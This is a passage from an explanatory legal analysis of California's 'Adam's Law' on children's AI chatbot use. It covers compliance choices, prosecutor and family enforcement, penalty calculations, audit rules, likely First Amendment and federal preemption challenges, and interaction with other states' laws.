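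The company has to maintain two versions of its product, pay people to review crisis flags, and carry out the risk assessments and tests. It may also give up some revenue. OpenAI, for example, doesn't show ads to users it predicts are under 18, although Adam's Law would allow some kinds of advertising to them.

#### Protections for everyone

A company that treats every user as a child doesn't have to sort them by age, but its adult users start with memory turned off and a two-hour daily limit. This would be a very bad choice for a general assistant that people use at work. It makes more sense for a small homework app whose users are nearly all children and rarely need more than two hours a day.

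Any company can extend individual protections to adults without choosing this option. A direct helpline button would suit adults too, because it works even if the company gets a user's age wrong. Time limits and memory settings are better applied by age group.

#### No children

In January 2026, Meta announced that it would temporarily stop teenagers from using its AI characters, chatbots with distinct personalities. It planned to restore access once it had built a new version with parental controls. According to Meta's help page, under-18s are still limited to Meta AI, its general assistant.

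This division is sensible because it lets teenagers keep a tool that can explain photosynthesis while removing the one most likely to become a substitute for a friend. But some will miss the characters and may look for them on a service with weaker safeguards or claim to be adults. A child who gets in that way has no parental controls or time limits, and in a crisis the company only has to give them the referral that SB 243 requires for all users.

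Excluding children from one product may save a company less work than it expects. Under the chaptered text that GovBuddy reproduces, the crisis protocol and default settings apply only to a chatbot that children may use, but the risk assessment applies to any new or substantially modified companion chatbot from an operator that allows child users. Read literally, the text would require Meta to assess its characters' risks to children even if it relaunched them for adults only, because Meta admits children to Meta AI. That assessment might be short, but it would have to consider how many children are likely to get past the age check.

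A company that sells only companion characters has a harder decision. If it excludes teenagers, it loses their subscriptions and perhaps their loyalty as adults, but the act bars it from offering them much of what makes such a product attractive, including simulated romance, claims of a special relationship and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Excluding teenagers will probably be cheaper for many of these companies, and it may well be better for the teenagers too.

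## Who enforces the duties, and could a court block them?

Public prosecutors can enforce all of Adam's Law. Families can sue if a breach of the crisis protocol, the default settings or certain other safeguards harms their child, but not over section 21812.5, which covers notice to parents and record-keeping after a death or serious self-harm. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no lawsuit seeking to block the law. Rulings on similar California laws suggest that the crisis duties and age checks would probably survive a challenge, while the risk assessment is more likely to be blocked.

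### What prosecutors can seek

Section 21816 of the chaptered text, which GovBuddy reproduces, lets the Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers sue an operator for any violation of the act. They can ask for up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, plus attorney's fees. Only the Attorney General is expressly allowed to seek an injunction, a court order to stop or change a practice. Local prosecutors' offices keep the penalties they win, which gives them some reason to bring cases.

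Suppose a company carelessly releases an update that turns on chatbot memory for 10,000 California children under 16 without their parents' approval. The maximum penalty for negligence is 10,000 × $5,000, or $50 million. If the company did it deliberately, the maximum is $150 million. If the update also turned on push notifications, a prosecutor could count a second violation for each child and double these figures. A court might award far less, but even $5 million would ruin many start-ups.

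Now suppose the company finds three children to be in imminent danger and negligently neither alerts their parents nor connects them to a helpline. The maximum penalty is $15,000. Because penalties depend on how many children a violation affects and not on how badly it hurts them, a memory error that harms nobody could bring a larger penalty than a mistake that leads to three deaths. If the company had never built the helpline connection, a prosecutor could argue that the violation affected every child on the service, which would make the maximum much higher.

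The act doesn't define "affected child", and the term is hard to apply to paperwork violations. A company that skips an audit may have affected all its child users or none of them. If it affected none, there is no penalty, and the Attorney General would have to rely on an injunction.

### What families can sue over

A child who suffers "an actual harm" because of a violation can sue for damages, attorney's fees and an injunction, and a parent or guardian can sue on the child's behalf. This right covers only paragraphs (1) to (5) of section 21812(d).

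| Duty | Prosecutor can sue | Harmed child can sue under Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocol, including the alert or helpline | Yes | Yes |
| Usage reminders and other safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Parent-only default settings | Yes | Yes |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on what the chatbot may tell a child | Yes | Yes |
| Usability tests and the incident reporting channel | Yes | No |
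| Notice to parents and record-keeping under section 21812.5 | Yes | No |
| Age determination, risk assessments, advertising and data rules, audits | Yes | No |

Financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", but physical harm has no minimum. A child who is annoyed that a chatbot remembered an argument probably has no claim, but a child who injures herself after a company ignored a threat it had identified may have a strong one.

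She would still have to prove that the violation caused her injury. The company could argue that it was free to choose the helpline over an alert, and that she wouldn't have pressed the button anyway. The second argument could succeed against a teenager who had turned down every earlier referral.

The omission of section 21812.5 is hard to defend. Suppose a company learns from a boy's conversations that he has seriously harmed himself, tells nobody and deletes the conversations. His parents can't sue under Adam's Law over either failure, even though the section is meant to inform them. If they sued over something else, they could ask the court to penalize the company for destroying evidence, but only if they found out the evidence had existed.

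The private right to sue also works less well when a child has died, because it belongs to the child. California law generally lets an estate pursue a dead person's claims, but parents seeking compensation for their own loss need to bring a wrongful death claim, as the Raines have. Proof that Adam's Law was breached could support such a claim, since California courts can treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence.

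Families can still sue under SB 243, for at least $1,000 per violation. LegiScan's *SB 243* (2025) sets no special threshold for emotional harm, so that law may be the easier route when a child never got a crisis referral. The company could reply that SB 243 only requires it to *maintain* a protocol, so one missed referral is not a violation.

### How failures would come to light

Anyone holding a child's phone can check whether push notifications are off, but it is much harder to discover that a company missed a crisis, because the company would have sent no alert and may have kept no record.

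Prosecutors can compare the operator's public child safety policy with how the product works. The operator must keep the policy accurate, but prosecutors can't learn from a high-level description how often the system fails.

Teachers or relatives may report failures through the operator's incident channel, but the act doesn't require the operator to answer the reports, publish them or send them to the state. The Attorney General's complaint system, due by January 1, 2028, should be more useful for finding patterns because it could collect complaints about one app from different families.

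The Office of Suicide Prevention must post data online from SB 243's annual reports, but the public will learn little from it about compliance with Adam's Law. The reports are limited to referral counts and the operator's protocols, so they can't show separate figures for children or how often a company alerted a parent. A company could publish those figures elsewhere, but neither law requires it to. The first reports, due in the second half of 2027 or later, will presumably cover 2026, before the new crisis duties begin. Referral counts are also hard to interpret, because a rise could be due to more users in distress, growth in the service or a more sensitive detector.

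#### The independent audits

Audits should reveal more, because the auditor has to describe how the operator tested its safeguards and explain any material departures from the law. The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before launch for a chatbot that comes out later. After that, operators need one every two years, and also before releasing a substantial modification that their own risk assessment shows to be riskier for children.

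Under the enacted text, the public will see only a high-level summary, which the operator must post within 90 days. The operator also sends a summary to the Attorney General, who can request the auditor's full report only "for cause", even though the evidence of cause may be in the report itself. In the spring versions of the bill, according to the digests that CalMatters reproduces, auditors would have sent their reports directly to the Attorney General, who would have published an annual report on them.

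The act contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate bill about AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), that bill became law on September 9, 2026, a day before Adam's Law. The second version therefore applies, assuming AB 1405 takes effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for a California statute passed in 2026.

The second version drops the detailed rules on auditors' independence and the requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 has its own independence rules. For example, auditors can't assess their own work or assign someone who had a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months.

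But those rules apply only to registered auditors, and the state has until January 1, 2029 to set up the registry. That is also the deadline for the first audits. A company could therefore hire an unregistered auditor in 2028, before either set of detailed independence rules applies. The act would require an "independent third-party auditor" but wouldn't define independence. This is probably an oversight. A company that wants a court to take its audit seriously should follow the AB 1405 rules anyway.

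Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when expectations are defined. Adam's Law sets few expectations for a crisis. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own definition of "imminent", but has little basis for deciding that the definition is too narrow.

Many companion apps probably fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, so they are exempt from audits until 2032. Companion apps did much worse than general assistants in the tests by Brewster and colleagues. It is reasonable to spare small companies the cost of an audit, but some of the riskiest products may go the longest without an outside check.

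### Could a court block the law?

Technology companies have been quick to challenge other California laws in court. Meta, TikTok and Google sued in November 2026 over a ban on addictive social media features for children that takes effect in January (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). The main duties in Adam's Law start six months after that ban, so a lack of lawsuits now doesn't mean the industry has accepted them. OpenAI seems unlikely to sue over a bill it supported, but a trade group such as NetChoice, whose members include Meta and Google, might.

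A challenger would probably ask for a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the case continues, and argue that the law is invalid on its face rather than only as applied to one company. *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a March ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, shows how hard that argument is to win. NetChoice challenged the state's 2022 design code for online services that children are likely to use. It had to establish everything the code applied to, then show that the unconstitutional applications were substantial in number compared with the legitimate ones, and it failed to do this for the code as a whole.

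Adam's Law also has a severability clause, so a court that blocked one duty could leave the others in force.

#### Free speech

The default settings are fairly easy to defend because they mostly regulate how the product works. California's 2024 social media law, SB 976, turns off personalized feeds for minors by default and sets a default limit of one hour a day on their feeds. In August 2026, federal judge Edward Davila refused to block those rules, calling a personalized feed "merely a mirror" of users' interests, not an expressive message (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The state would make a similar argument about memory and notifications.

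In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), an earlier ruling on SB 976, the Ninth Circuit found that NetChoice was likely to defeat a rule on "like" counts but not one that makes minors' accounts private by default. A court may therefore block a rule even if it takes the form of a default setting.

The two-hour daily limit in Adam's Law is more vulnerable to a court challenge than the limit in SB 976, which applies only to a feed. After two hours, Adam's Law stops a child from chatting at all, even about a history essay or a medical worry. California would reply that a parent can lift the limit and that the same information is available elsewhere, but this is less convincing for a child who is afraid to ask a parent.

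Rules on what a chatbot tells a child are at greater risk of being blocked. In contrasting feeds with content moderation, Davila said moderation can be expressive and gave a decision to bar self-harm content as an example of a value judgment. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. If they are, California would probably have to show that its ban on encouraging self-harm is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It has a good chance, because preventing children's suicides is a very compelling interest. The bans on excessive flattery and on claiming a special relationship with the child would be harder to justify.

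Companies could also object to the messages they have to display. NetChoice is challenging AB 56, a California law that requires mental health warnings on social media (Bilyk, 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*). NetChoice argues that the law forces services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that a court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado. But courts generally accept required disclosures more readily when they are factual, and a hotline number or a notice that the child is talking to an AI is a plain fact rather than a disputed claim about what a product does to people.

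Letting operators contact either a parent or a helpline in an imminent crisis weakens the law's protection, but it helps the state defend the law in court because a company that objects to contacting parents doesn't have to do so. The duty is also more concrete than the one in an Arkansas law that NetChoice is challenging, which would prohibit design features that could "cause" a user's suicide, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026). California's law requires an operator to respond only to a threat it has found, so the operator doesn't have to predict what will cause a death.

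The risk assessment is probably the major duty most vulnerable to a legal challenge. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction against the design code's requirement that companies assess and mitigate risks to children, and that requirement remains blocked. California would argue that the code made companies judge whether online material was harmful, whereas Adam's Law makes them test their own product. The difference is real, but a court might not find it sufficient. If a court blocked the assessment, problems would be harder to find before launch, but the crisis protocol and default settings could remain in force.

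Adam's Law could also be challenged as vague. In the March ruling, the Ninth Circuit left the code's limits on dark patterns and data use blocked because they didn't clearly define what they prohibited. The dark-pattern ban in Adam's Law is narrower, since it covers only the interfaces for the law's own safety features. The law doesn't define "imminent", but the duty to act starts only when the operator itself finds an imminent threat, so a company would have trouble arguing that it didn't know when the duty applied.

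#### Age checks for adults

In April, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that a children's safety bill shouldn't create new obligations for adult users (CalChamber, 2026). The enacted text limits most protections to children, but companies must still check adults' ages or give them the children's settings. An adult who wants to ask a chatbot about depression may reasonably object to showing an ID first.

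California can rely on the March ruling, in which the Ninth Circuit lifted the block on the design code's age-estimation requirement. The court couldn't conclude from the record before it that the requirement violated the First Amendment on its face. The state can also argue that a phone's age signal is less intrusive than a face scan because it gives the company only an age bracket.

That ruling doesn't guarantee that age checks will start on time. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that when NetChoice previously renewed its challenge to the design code, the state agreed to a temporary stay of enforcement. A similar stay could delay Adam's Law even if California eventually won.

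Adam's Law borrows SB 976's age standard for users whose devices send no signal. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice's challenge to the SB 976 age checks was premature. It will be harder to call a challenge premature once the Attorney General's regulations are final and the checks begin in 2027. If a court then struck down the checks, Adam's Law would lose its main way of establishing age in a web browser.

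#### Federal privacy law

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts the collection of personal information from children under 13 and lets parents have it deleted. That deletion right could conflict with section 21812.5. If the parents of a 12-year-old ask a company to delete her conversations after a suicide attempt, COPPA would probably require deletion, but California requires the company to keep the relevant records for three years.

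California could answer a COPPA challenge with section 21818, under which the act never requires an operator to violate federal law. An operator could follow COPPA for children covered by that law and preserve the records of older children. In the design code case, the district court thought NetChoice's COPPA argument was unlikely to succeed, partly because the parties had said so little about it. The ruling therefore gives California only modest support.

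#### Federal preemption

The November suits against the social media ban also rely on Section 230, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*. This federal statute protects online services from liability for content other people provide. It fits chatbots poorly, because the company's own system writes the replies, and it is even less relevant to a time limit or a helpline button. The district court in the design code case also thought NetChoice's arguments about Section 230 and interstate commerce were unlikely to succeed, again after little briefing.

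A federal statute that expressly overrode state chatbot laws would be a greater threat, because it could cancel the crisis duties even if they were constitutional. California's severability clause wouldn't save them. A president generally can't override state laws by executive order without authority from Congress.

### Other states and the complaint about inconsistent rules

Eichen and Leong note that many other state chatbot laws depend on what an operator knows about a user's age. A company could therefore have to protect a 15-year-old in Fresno starting with her first conversation, but not a 15-year-old in another state if it has never learned her age.

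The crisis duties may be easier to combine. Oregon's duty to connect teenagers in crisis to human care resembles California's helpline option, so a one-touch connection to 988 would probably meet much of what both laws require. If another state made parental alerts compulsory, a company could satisfy that state and California by sending the alert and showing the 988 button. A compulsory alert with no exception for a dangerous parent would be harder to handle. California wouldn't prohibit that alert, but the company would have to choose between obeying the other state's law and protecting the child.

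Companies that operate nationally have a fair complaint about cost, because they must either know where each user lives and maintain different settings or apply the strictest rules everywhere. CIO Dive reports that when Newsom signed AB 1405, OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments but called California's approach a step in the right direction.

It is much harder to argue that the state laws make compliance impossible, because each generally covers users in its own state. Adam's Law also reduces some of the duplication by letting companies reuse a risk assessment or audit done for another law if its scope is similar enough, and largely the same age checks should meet Colorado's requirements. The complaint is strongest for the default settings. An assessment or audit from another state can't replace a two-hour limit, and a company that doesn't want to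 impose that limit on every American teenager will have to find out which ones are in California.
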